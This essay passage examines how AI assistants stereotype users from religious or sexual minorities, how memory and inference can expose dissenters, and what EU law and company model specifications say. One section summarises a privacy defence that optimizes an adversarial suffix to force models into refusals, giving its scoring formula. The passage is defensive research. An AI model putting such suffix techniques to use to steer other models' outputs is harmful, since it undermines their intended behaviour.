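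Anne Phillips supports multicultural policies, but in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007) she criticizes the habit of explaining minorities' behaviour by their culture while treating the majority's as individual choice. For example, people may wonder why a Dane turns down a beer, but they think they already know why a Muslim does.

Amartya Sen, in *Identity and Violence* (2006), stresses that everyone belongs to many groups at once and can decide which of them matters in a given situation. The host is a Muslim, but she is also a manager entertaining her team and perhaps an ambitious cook. By basing the menu mainly on her religion, the assistant has decided for her which of these matters most.

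Norms against drinking are real and families enforce them, and none of this refutes the 80 percent figure. The critics object to going from "most members disapprove" to "the culture disapproves", which treats the remaining members as outsiders.

In *Identity, Authenticity, Survival* (1994), Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that identities such as being black or gay come with scripts, which are expectations about how a proper member lives. He worries that people whose group gains recognition, such as a gay man who wins respect as a gay man, may then have to follow the script. He thinks this is much better than contempt, but he would like other options.

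An assistant that supports dissenters can also make wrong assumptions about them. If the host said that she had left Islam, the assistant might suggest champagne to celebrate. But she may continue to avoid alcohol because she prefers to, or because her mother still comes to dinner.

### The case for group defaults

Some philosophers defend judging people by their group. Beeghly quotes Richard Arneson, who finds nothing morally wrong with responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators, and Frederick Schauer, who doubts that the objection to sound generalizations is plausible. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling, by intuition or algorithm, as a universal feature of human thought and practice, but acknowledges how unfair it can seem to an ambitious young woman whose employer expects women to leave work to raise children.

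A defender of the lemonade menu can also argue that most Muslims in this situation would presumably be glad to get a menu without alcohol and without having to ask. Otherwise they would have to check every recipe for wine. A generic menu isn't neutral either, since serving wine with every course is the custom of particular countries, and users who don't share it would have to opt out each time. Wrongly leaving out alcohol is also a much less serious mistake than wrongly including it, because a host who drinks can add a bottle to her shopping list, while one who avoids alcohol may learn only after dinner that the beef was braised in wine.

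Asking everyone has drawbacks too. With 100 such users, the assistant would question 80 people who keep to the norm to help 20 who don't. One question about alcohol is harmless, but further ones about prayer, clothes and dating would soon feel like an examination. A woman who has just said that she is Muslim may also take "Do you drink?" to mean that the assistant doubts her sincerity.

This is a good defence of leaving wine off a menu. It doesn't justify telling the host that she disapproves of wine, because the menu alone serves the majority just as well. The defence is also weaker for other subjects. The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that members often don't want tailoring, and a wrong guess about sexuality or leaving a religion does far more harm than one about wine.

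Critics can reply that errors do the most harm to the people least able to correct them. The host can ask for wine, but a student whose father reads his messages can't, and neither can someone who has never heard of a Muslim who disagrees with the rule. If 15 of the 20 users who drink correct the assistant and suffer 1 unit of harm each, while the other 5 stay silent and suffer 20 units each, the silent users suffer 100 of the 115 units. A developer who relied on complaints would hear only from the other 15 and conclude that the default did almost no harm.

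But a question would not help most of these five. A student who doesn't dare write "I drink" unprompted is unlikely to write it when an assistant asks. Some people in the majority also can't correct mistakes, such as an elderly immigrant who keeps the rule, reads little English and doesn't recognize the word "Burgundy" in a recipe.

The reply shows that a default should be judged by what happens to users who say nothing, and that the best answers don't require anyone to reveal something private. A menu that listed drinks with and without alcohol would suit both the student and the host, and the other 80 users would have one more line to read. The reply doesn't show that group defaults are worse than generic ones.

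### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) discuss algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. They argue that before applying a rule in a way that harms someone, a decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, rather than presume that the rule suits her because its average accuracy is high. In their view, the greater the possible harm, the more care is due, and a cursory look is enough when the risk is very low.

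They compare this with American death penalty law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

Under the proposed right, a decision-maker first assesses the possible harm, then how far the rule is tailored to the individual, and then how much uncertainty remains. More tailoring doesn't always reduce uncertainty. If a medical system compares a patient only with people who have the same height and weight history, it may find hardly any. Some uncertainty also remains however much data is available. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of a rule that predicts at birth who will commit murder. Even if the rule used everything knowable about a newborn, too much would depend on later events to justify locking the child up for life.

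Dissenters are exceptions for one of the four reasons the paper describes, which is that the data may not distinguish between two kinds of people. For example, an admissions office that looks only at grades and degree subjects can't tell which applicants learned to program at work. Similarly, an assistant that knows only that its users are Muslim can't tell which of them drink.

Someone can violate the right even when they reach the correct result. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes give the correct sentence, but it would still wrong everyone it sentenced. Similarly, an assistant that left the alcohol warning out of its advice on sleeping tablets for all Muslim users would wrong even those who never drink.

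Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on American employment law, in which a person challenges a decision, the decision-maker defends it, and the person can then propose a better alternative. This doesn't work as well for advice. Someone who gets a suggested menu from an assistant is free to ignore it, so she doesn't need a formal way to challenge it. She would also have to know that the assistant had made an assumption before she could challenge it, and in tests by Kantharuban and colleagues, models' responses often stated that a person's race had not been used when the recommendations had varied with it.

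Another difference is that official decisions often have a cautious option, while advice may not. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can grant bail, which spares the defendant harm but may put others at risk. If a gay man from a religious family asks an assistant whether to tell his parents, encouraging him and discouraging him can both do him serious harm, and so can a vague answer if he has to decide that week. Trying to choose the least harmful answer doesn't help much if the assistant can't tell which one that is.

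The concern about scale does carry over. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one recruiter underrates may appeal to the next. Cen and Raghavan warn that if many employers use the same algorithm, it may reject the same person repeatedly. Similarly, a dissenter who gets bad advice from an aunt can ask a cousin. Zhang and colleagues found that different models tend to give similar answers, so asking a second chatbot may help her less.

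The right would also shift the burden of proof to developers. At present, a user who doesn't fit the default has to notice the problem and object. If developers had to justify tailoring answers by religion on high-stakes questions, they would need evidence that it works for members who reject the relevant norm. High average accuracy would not be enough, because a system can achieve it and still be wrong about every one of those members.

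## Risks of exposure and the rules on sensitive inferences

For people who hide their dissent, an assistant's correct guess about their beliefs can do more harm than a wrong one. An assistant that mistakes a secret atheist for a believer gives him poor advice, but if his father picks up the family tablet and finds a chat about prayer times, the son's secret is safe. If the assistant correctly infers that the son no longer believes, it might suggest a podcast by former Muslims, and his father could find that too.

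Wrong guesses can also do harm. A relative who saw one of ChatGPT's misplaced Grindr recommendations could not have known it was a mistake.

### How a secret gets out

Stored memory makes exposure more likely because it brings old information into new conversations. Suppose the man at his sister's wedding shares an account with his mother. She asks for help with a toast, and the assistant offers to leave out jokes about her son marrying next, since he finds the subject painful. The suggestion is considerate, but it may lead her to ask the question he was hoping to avoid.

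Assistants that act for a user can also reveal private information directly to other people. In *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, warns that such a system may share personal information without permission while completing a task, for example by mentioning a user's health in a message to a colleague. Similarly, an assistant declining a family lunch for a user might tell his relatives that he will be at a Pride march.

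The forum also notes that people confide in chatbots, which makes chat records attractive to criminals and law enforcement. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia had searched LGBT people's phones for photos and chats to use against them. A chatbot history may reveal more than those photos and chats, because people ask chatbots about things they have told nobody.

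Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The case had nothing to do with religion or sexuality, but a user who had deleted a chat for safety could not have stopped OpenAI from keeping it.

### Where dissent is a crime

ILGA World, a federation of LGBT organizations, counts more than 60 UN member states that criminalize consensual same-sex acts, about a third of the total. In about a dozen of them, courts can impose the death penalty or the law is unclear on whether they can. Mali criminalized such acts in 2024 and Burkina Faso in 2025.

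Pew Research Center found that 22 of 198 countries and territories had laws against apostasy (abandoning a religion) in 2019, and 79 had laws against blasphemy. Apostasy laws threaten people who leave, while blasphemy laws can also threaten reformers who stay, because a prosecutor may treat an argument against a rule as an insult to the faith.

These counts are only a rough guide to the danger one person faces. Some of the 79 are European countries that seldom prosecute blasphemy, and a family can punish a daughter for leaving its religion even where leaving is legal.

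### What European law protects

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organizations from processing data that reveals a person's religious beliefs or ethnic origin, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. For a chatbot, the most useful exception is the user's explicit consent.

A message such as "I'm gay" clearly falls under the article, but it was less clear whether clues did. The EU Court of Justice considered this in 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian law against conflicts of interest. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the law required people who received public funds to declare their interests and those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". The authorities published the declarations online. Someone who was penalized for not filing one challenged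 the penalty.

A declaration that names a man's male partner doesn't state his sexual orientation, but a reader can deduce it. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the court held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes that phrase from the ruling.

The court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. So if an assistant saves a note that the woman who asked for Ramadan recipes is Muslim, Article 9 probably covers the note even if she left Islam years ago.

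This reading protects dissenters in principle, but it is hard to apply. If a recipe can reveal a religion, so can a holiday date, a surname or a remark about a grandmother, and most long chats contain at least one such detail. It is also unclear whether the law covers an inference that a model makes internally, such as the representation of a user that Neplenbroek and colleagues detected in Gemma, if nobody stores or reads it.

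The EU's AI Act has a stricter but narrower rule. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by traits including religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Biometric data come from the body or physical behaviour, such as a face or a voice. The ban would cover a system that guessed a man's sexual orientation from the sound of his voice, but not one that guessed it from a transcript of the same words, so users have to rely on the GDPR for text.

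### When the record shows that someone left

A former member may want an organization to erase a label, not just correct it. In a case now before the Court of Justice, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them.

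On 1 October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the court, said in a non-binding opinion that people can ask to be erased from such registers. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), she would let the national court decide whether the church has compelling grounds to keep the entry, such as administering the sacraments correctly.

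A crossed-out but legible entry shows both that the man belonged and that he left. The same problem arises when a user corrects an assistant's memory. If a woman tells the assistant that she isn't Muslim any more, and it changes "is Muslim" to "has left Islam", the new note is more accurate but much more dangerous in a country that punishes apostasy. She would be safer if the assistant deleted the first note and saved nothing in its place.

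### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, a draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify EU digital law, leaked. It would have limited Article 9's protection largely to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. The protection would still have covered the statement "I am Muslim" but not a conclusion drawn from Ramadan recipes. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, called this a fundamental change but acknowledged that the current rule is hard to handle because AI can make almost anything relevant.

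The Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

The published proposal contains a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI systems. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS, the EU's own data protection supervisor, describe it as covering "incidental and residual" processing. They welcome the aim but want a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a system's life. The exception makes most sense for stray facts in training data, such as a forum post in which someone mentions their church. A company that saved a user's religion to tailor answers could hardly call that data incidental.

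The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council's text keeps the current definition of personal data and adds safeguards to the AI exception.

Reports differ on how the text would treat people's objections to the use of their personal data for AI. Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech* reports that a company's "legitimate interest" in using the data would automatically outweigh those objections. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb calls this a gift to American technology companies. But Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies would still have to rely on the GDPR's existing legal basis and that people would keep their right to object. For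 data about religion or sexuality, a legitimate interest isn't enough in any case, because a company also needs an exception to Article 9.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February. So as of December 2026 none of these changes is law, and indirect clues still have the protection the court gave them in 2022.

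### What companies promise about memory

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each say they limit what their assistants remember or assume about users. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it was steering the system away from saving sensitive details, such as health information, unless users asked. In January 2026, when Google let Gemini draw on people's email and photos, it said Gemini would try not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but would discuss them if asked. Anthropic offers incognito chats, which Claude doesn't add to its memory. ChatGPT has a similar temporary mode, although OpenAI may keep a copy of those chats for up to 30 days.

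The first two promises cover what a system does on its own initiative, so they don't rule out mistakes about what a user has asked for. Dash and colleagues' analysis of saved memories suggests that such mistakes were common in ChatGPT, but they didn't study Gemini or Claude. A promise about saved notes also protects people less once an assistant can search their old conversations.

Incognito chats rely on users to know before they start that a conversation will become sensitive. Someone who asks about funeral readings may not have planned to mention, 20 minutes later, that he stopped believing in God.

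### How well people can hide the clues

Users could also protect themselves by leaving out details that reveal personal attributes, if they knew which details those were. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 Americans in *Beyond PII*. Each participant read four short comments from the synthetic benchmark by Yukhymenko and colleagues and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes of the writer. The researchers then told the participant which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent this without changing its meaning.

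On average, people recognized the exposed attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. People who used chatbots daily did no better than those who rarely used them.

Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked, even though participants now knew what to hide. ChatGPT succeeded with 50 percent of the comments on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that looks for explicit personal details, did worse than the participants.

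The researchers compared strategies in 124 of the participants' rewrites, choosing equal numbers of successes and failures where they could. The success rates in this sample are therefore higher than those for rewrites in general. If half of the sample succeeded, dividing each strategy's odds of success by about 2.6 corrects for this. The last column shows the result, which is approximate because some strategies appeared in as few as a dozen rewrites.

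| Strategy | Share of sampled rewrites using it (%) | Success in the sample (%) | Estimated success overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the text ambiguous | 11 | 71 | 49 |
| Using a more general term | 19 | 67 | 43 |
| Deleting the clue | 33 | 63 | 40 |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10 | 58 | 35 |
| Paraphrasing | 60 | 37 | 18 |

The most popular strategy, rewording the text, was also the least effective because people often kept the clue. For example, someone replaced "driving them around" with "gave them rides", and the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" worked because it removed the detail that the inference depended on.

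Removing a clue did not always prevent the inference. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married, partly because people with families often are. Guessing from what is typical may also help a gay man who hides every sign of a boyfriend, since a model with no other evidence will probably guess that he is straight.

The study didn't include religion or sexual orientation, and participants read other people's comments. Someone who has hidden his sexuality for ten years may be much better at noticing what would reveal it. He can also ask a different question instead of disguising the facts. For example, if the man at the wedding asks how to answer relatives who want to know when he'll marry, he will get much of the help he needs, and plenty of straight people ask the same thing.

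### A technical defence

*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic, two-part defence for people who post text online and don't want strangers to profile them with a language model.

The first rewrites the text. It uses an open model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each word, to find the words most likely to reveal an attribute. A second model predicts the attribute and writes out its reasoning step by step. A rewriting model then edits the words and passages that this reasoning relied on, and the process repeats.

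The second part leaves the text alone and adds a string of characters, called a suffix, that makes a model refuse to profile the writer. The program changes random pieces of the suffix $s$ and keeps the changes that raise the score

$$J(s) = \log p(y_1 = \text{"I"}) + \beta \log p(y_2 \in R \mid y_1 = \text{"I"})$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first two tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reply, $R$ contains "cannot" and "apologize", and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. A high score means that the reply will probably begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Calculating it requires the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could use this part only with open models.

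The table shows how often models guessed an attribute correctly on one synthetic dataset, in percent, with GPT-4o as the rewriting model.

| Model making the guess | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 18.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7 | 18.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 26.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 23.8 | – |

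The near-zero figures overstate what the suffix adds, because an attacker can still guess when the model refuses. When Yan and colleagues assumed that attackers would guess at random after a refusal, the success rate with both parts was about 13 to 14 percent for the three open models in the table, only four to six percentage points lower than with rewriting alone. An attacker who noticed the suffix could also delete it.

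Rewriting was less effective on a second dataset, where GPT-4o still guessed correctly 34 percent of the time. As in *Beyond PII*, the main tests didn't cover religion or sexual orientation.

A more basic problem with this method is that a person who fears leaving a record must send GPT-4o the text that contains signs he is gay before it can hide them. A rewriting model on his own device would avoid this. The method also suits public posts better than requests for advice, because an assistant can't take account of a danger that the user has edited out.

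### Warning people without profiling them

The same trade-off applies to laws and company policies. A system that may not infer users' religion or sexuality can't warn them about dangers they face because of these traits unless they disclose them, and the people in most danger have the strongest reasons not to disclose them.

An assistant can often give a general warning instead of inferring something sensitive about the user. Suppose a man in Cairo asks which dating apps are popular there. The assistant can mention that Egyptian police have used such apps to trap gay men without guessing his sexual orientation. It can give the same warning to everyone who asks, because most people won't need it but it takes only a few seconds to read.

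This doesn't work for every question. Suppose a woman living in Germany asks what to pack for a month with her parents in Pakistan. In earlier chats she drafted posts, under her own name, about why she left Islam. An assistant that connected the two could warn her that people in Pakistan have gone to prison, and some have died, over accusations of blasphemy. Without that connection, it would give her only ordinary packing advice, because it couldn't reasonably warn everyone packing for Pakistan about blasphemy and every other risk that some traveller might face.

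In her case, a ban on inference could do more harm than good, although a memory of those drafts would be dangerous if an officer at the airport searched her phone. The wording of the warning also matters, because "Since you have left Islam, you may be in danger" would expose her to anyone reading over her shoulder. "Check whether anything you have posted about religion or politics could cause trouble there" would give her the same chance to reconsider the trip, and her mother could read it without learning that she has left Islam.

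## Ways to use cultural knowledge without assigning users the group's views

Suppose a 24-year-old woman in Birmingham tells an AI assistant that her parents, who are conservative Sunni Muslims from Pakistan, have found her a husband. She lives with them and asks how to refuse. An assistant that assumed she held her community's typical views might suggest she pray about it and give the man a chance. One that ignored her background might tell her it's her life and she should set a boundary.

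Five designs could help an assistant do better than that. Nobody seems to have tested a complete version of any of them on dissenters, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that tested only parts of a design or studied people who weren't dissenters.

### Knowledge about the user's surroundings

In one design, the assistant uses group membership only to predict the user's circumstances, such as laws, relatives' reactions and sources of help. It can use the religion and origin of a user's parents to guess how they will react, but not to guess what the user wants.

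The assistant can help her without taking a view on whether she should marry. It can tell her that forcing someone to marry has been a crime in England and Wales since 2014, and that courts can issue orders to protect people at risk. It can suggest that she speak soon to an uncle her father listens to, because refusing will embarrass her parents more once other families have heard about the match. If she fears that her parents will take her abroad, it can refer her to the government's Forced Marriage Unit.

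Models apply local norms much better when the prompt includes them. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models on NormAd-ETI, one of the two collections behind PACT. The models had to decide whether a character's behaviour followed a country's etiquette, broke it or did neither. On average, they were right 48.6 percent of the time without the relevant norm and 66.9 percent with it. Developers might therefore get better results by retrieving laws and customs from a reliable source than by relying on a model's memory. But a model can have accurate information about a norm and still expect the user to follow it, as models in PACT often did, especially with locals.

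This design can also stereotype the user's relatives. The woman's father may be relieved if she refuses, because the match was his brother's idea. The assistant should drop its guess about him once she describes him. It could also ask what happened when a cousin turned someone down.

### Questions when the answer depends on values

An assistant can also ask about a user's values instead of assuming them. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's example was an assistant that "cleans up" a computer desktop by deleting the files, but advice can also rest on a wrong assumption about what the user wants.

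The woman has said that she wants to refuse, so asking whether she is sure would only add to the pressure. But she hasn't said whether she objects to this man or to any arranged match. If she objects only to him, she could tell her parents what kind of husband she would accept. But if she doesn't want an arranged marriage at all, telling them that would soon lead them to suggest another man.

A question is worth asking if

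$$p\,a\,H > q$$

where $p$ is the chance that the assistant's assumption is wrong, $a$ is the chance that a user in that position would correct it when asked, $H$ is the harm of acting on the wrong assumption, and $q$ is the burden of the question. Suppose $q$ is 1. At the dinner party in the earlier example, $p$ was 0.2. If $a$ is 0.75 and a missing bottle of wine does 1 unit of harm, the left side is only 0.15, so the assistant should just suggest a menu. If it is equally likely that the woman objects to the man or to arranged marriage, and wrong advice does 20 units of harm, the left side is 7.5.

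The closest evidence from dissenters' own situations comes from the test by Lissak and colleagues. Detailed instructions, including one to ask about family, culture and religion, improved most of ChatGPT's scores. The test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have used the teenagers' answers.

If she can't answer honestly, perhaps because her brother reads her messages, the assistant can explain both what to say if she dislikes this man and what to say if she doesn't want her parents to choose for her. She can then use the part that applies without revealing which it is.

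### The range of views inside the community

A third design describes the views members of a community hold, how common each is and who holds it. This would help the woman if her father argues that a good Muslim daughter accepts her parents' choice.

The Hanafi school, which most Sunnis in Pakistan follow, does not let a guardian marry off an adult woman without her consent. Classical jurists in the other three Sunni schools generally let a father do so if his daughter had never been married, although many scholars today insist on consent. A woman whose family is Hanafi can therefore tell them that their school supports her right to refuse, without rejecting her religion. The assistant should also tell her that her relatives may care more about a promise between two families than about a religious ruling.

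Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models can produce a wider range of answers when a prompt asks for one, but they did not test whether the answers accurately represented any community's minority. A model may invent a reform movement or attribute a ruling to the wrong school, which is a real concern because GPT-4o often makes mistakes about Islamic law. An assistant should therefore name a source that the woman can check before she repeats the claim to her father.

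### Stated preferences that last

Under a fourth design, the user's statements about her values override the system's inferences, including in later conversations. If the woman says she won't marry a man her parents choose, the assistant doesn't treat her requests for an Eid menu and a reading for her grandfather's funeral as evidence against that statement. Her statement applies only to marriage, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants to leave home or stop praying.

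Developers would have to build this in deliberately. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, stereotypical content sometimes outweighed a stated identity, and correcting this required access to the model's activations. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing dissenters by using incongruous personas, but they tested whether models could express an unusual view, not whether models would retain a user's view for months.

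People also need to be able to change their minds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI's current rules apply to a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake without mentioning that instruction, the model should check first, but if they say they want the cake despite the instruction, it should order it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model shouldn't ask when the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, because the instruction wasn't meant to cover those.

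The same distinctions would help the woman. Suppose she says in March that she will refuse any match, then asks in June what to wear to meet a suitor's parents. She may have changed her mind, or she may be going to please her mother before she says no. In either case, the assistant can help her choose an outfit and keep the March statement as her stated view until she withdraws it.

thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly than OpenAI allows. The woman could have good reason to want this. She might ask the assistant to be suspicious if a message from her account ever says that she has agreed to marry, but her brother could cancel that instruction in one sentence if he had her phone. A lock that nobody could remove would be worse, because she might really want to marry someone. A delay of a day before the change takes effect would give her some protection from her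 brother without trapping her.

### Assumptions that users can see and correct

The fifth design shows users what the system has assumed about them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the person what it is assuming and lets them correct it.

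The assistant could tell the woman that it has assumed she wants to keep living with her parents. She can then correct the assumption in the same conversation, without a stored profile. A separate profile page is easier to overlook. In the 2025 field study by Wang and colleagues, most ChatGPT users did not know they could inspect its saved memories.

OpenAI also wants models to work what they know about a user into their answers silently or naturally when possible, according to thezvi. This is harmless when the model remembers the name of a user's restaurant, but if it silently made a wrong assumption about the woman's values, she couldn't correct it. Developers could solve this problem by having the assistant mention an assumption whenever the opposite assumption would change its advice.

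A more serious limitation is that a system can show only the assumptions it has recorded. A profile page can list a note that says "Muslim", but not every association in the model's activations or every old chat that might affect an answer. Asking the model about its assumptions is also unreliable, as Kantharuban and colleagues found.

The profile itself is a danger to someone who hides her plans, so she needs to be able to completely erase a line such as "plans to refuse an arranged marriage."

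### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. A model that filled gaps in that understanding with the group's typical views could serve dissenters poorly.

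OpenAI's rules on context address part of this problem. The model should give a user both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision even if she has called herself a committed Democrat. She can ask for a partisan view, but Infobae reports that the model shouldn't assume she wants one based on its guess about what she'd like to hear. By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't limit the woman in Birmingham to religious advice just because she is Muslim. OpenAI does want the model to adapt the style of its answers to the user's language and culture.

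In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI also warns against paternalism, objecting to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will choose as a decision she has already made. It could warn the woman that her parents may stop speaking to her, but it shouldn't assume in its advice that she will give in.

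Another new rule is harder to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a default about following relevant social norms. This would help the woman if it made the model as discreet as a good counsellor, but it would hurt her if the model treated obedience to parents as the relevant norm. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model how to handle difficult cases. Deciding whose norms are relevant in a family dispute is one of those difficult cases.

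Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on detailed rules. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to ask when something is truly ambiguous, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Its passage on pluralism asks Claude to help people on their own terms, avoid flattening the world's diversity, and honour existing institutions and forms of life. Arranged marriage is such an institution, so a reader could cite the passage on behalf of either the woman or her parents. The right to make decisions about one's own life favours the woman, since it is her marriage.

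These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. In March 2026, before this version came out, OpenAI published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts to test compliance with 225 parts of an earlier version. GPT-5 Thinking rated each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and an answer passed if the median was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent.

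The model with the highest score also judged the answers and may have favoured its own, although researchers checked the grading rules against human labels. The test had fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec, so it provides little evidence about any single rule on assumptions. Guo and Wolfe also warn that they used simple, everyday situations and didn't weight the prompts by importance.

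*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own rules. It used each developer's models as judges, because a model should at least satisfy its own developer's judge. Even by this standard, it found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. A judge from the same developer may also share the model's biases, and so approve an answer that assumes a Muslim daughter wants to please her parents.

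### Debate between models

Ki and colleagues tried to improve cultural knowledge by combining several models. In their system, two small models each receive a NormAd-ETI story and the relevant norm, and decide whether the character's behaviour fits the norm. They comment on each other's decisions and decide again. If they still disagree, a third model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the debate and makes the final decision. A second version, in which each small model can reflect on its own answer instead of commenting on the other's, was slightly less accurate on average.

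The table gives average accuracy and parity. Parity is a method's accuracy for a group of countries divided by its accuracy for English-speaking countries, so 1 means equal accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average parity |
|---|---|---|
| Small model without the norm | 48.6 | 0.905 |
| Small model with the norm | 66.9 | 0.960 |
| Small model that reviews its own answer | 68.9 | 0.969 |
| Debate between two small models, with a judge | 76.3 | 0.972 |
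| The judge alone, with the norm | 79.2 | 0.964 |

Debate helped the small models, but the larger model that judged the debates was more accurate on its own than the average debate. In the version shown here, only 2 of the 21 pairs of small models beat the judge, by half a percentage point. A developer who can run the larger model would therefore gain little accuracy from debate, though results were slightly more even across countries with it.

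Ki and colleagues did not test the system on dissenters, and their benchmark couldn't have shown whether the system helps dissenters. Each story has one correct label, and a character who rejects a norm counts as breaking it. The people who checked the underlying material included religious leaders, community experts and researchers. Better accuracy on such stories could help an assistant predict how the woman's relatives will see her behaviour, but not what she wants.

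Debate also tends to produce agreement. Both small models were right 29.5 percent of the time before they exchanged comments and 63.7 percent afterwards. That is an improvement when there is one right answer, but when members of a community disagree, an assistant should report the disagreement. Ki and colleagues suggest giving models roles in future debates, such as speaking for a particular country. A developer could adapt this by having one model argue as a conforming member and another as a reformer, and showing the user both arguments. This would work only if the second model could play a reformer convincingly, and earlier models were worse at that than at playing a typical member.

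### Identity as a changing state

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, object to treating identity as a fixed attribute at all. They study simulated populations, in which a model plays many people whose profiles never change. Real people act differently as employees, parents or friends, and each identity has its own norms. In simplified notation, the paper describes a person's behaviour $B$ at a given moment as

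$$B = f(S, I, X) + e$$

where $S$ is what stays stable about the person, $I$ is the identity that the situation brings out, $X$ is the situation and $e$ is noise. An ordinary persona leaves out $I$, so the model has to improvise it.

A test of this idea used personality scores from the posts of 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, each from a different forum. Only about 1 percent of the variation in scores was between people, and the rest was between posts by the same person. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played these people with fixed profiles, 91 percent of the variation was between people. Adding a step that first chose an identity to suit the forum lowered this to 29 percent, which was closer to real behaviour but still far too high.

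None of the methods captured how a particular person differed from others of the same general type in a particular situation. The correlation between simulated and real differences was 0.026 for fixed profiles and 0.004 for changing identities. The new method made the simulated people more changeable but no more like the individuals they represented.

A second test used a published survey of 829 Black American adults, each of whom saw one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Relative to another advertisement, the blood-pressure advertisement drew less favourable responses from both people who trusted the healthcare system and people who distrusted it than from people who were neutral. The changing-identity method matched the direction of two of the six published effects. Fixed profiles matched five, but they matched none after the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's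 theme. Guessing would match three on average, so neither method looks reliable.

Harry and Feng also prove that no fixed persona, however detailed, can track a person's individual reactions to situations. The proof assumes that the persona contains no information about those reactions beyond the person's demographics and type of identity, and that the situations people are in reveal nothing more about them. If these assumptions hold only roughly, the persona and the reactions can be slightly correlated. The result depends mostly on the first assumption, which needn't hold for an assistant. If the woman says she keeps quiet in front of her father but tells her aunt what she thinks, even a fixed profile can record this.

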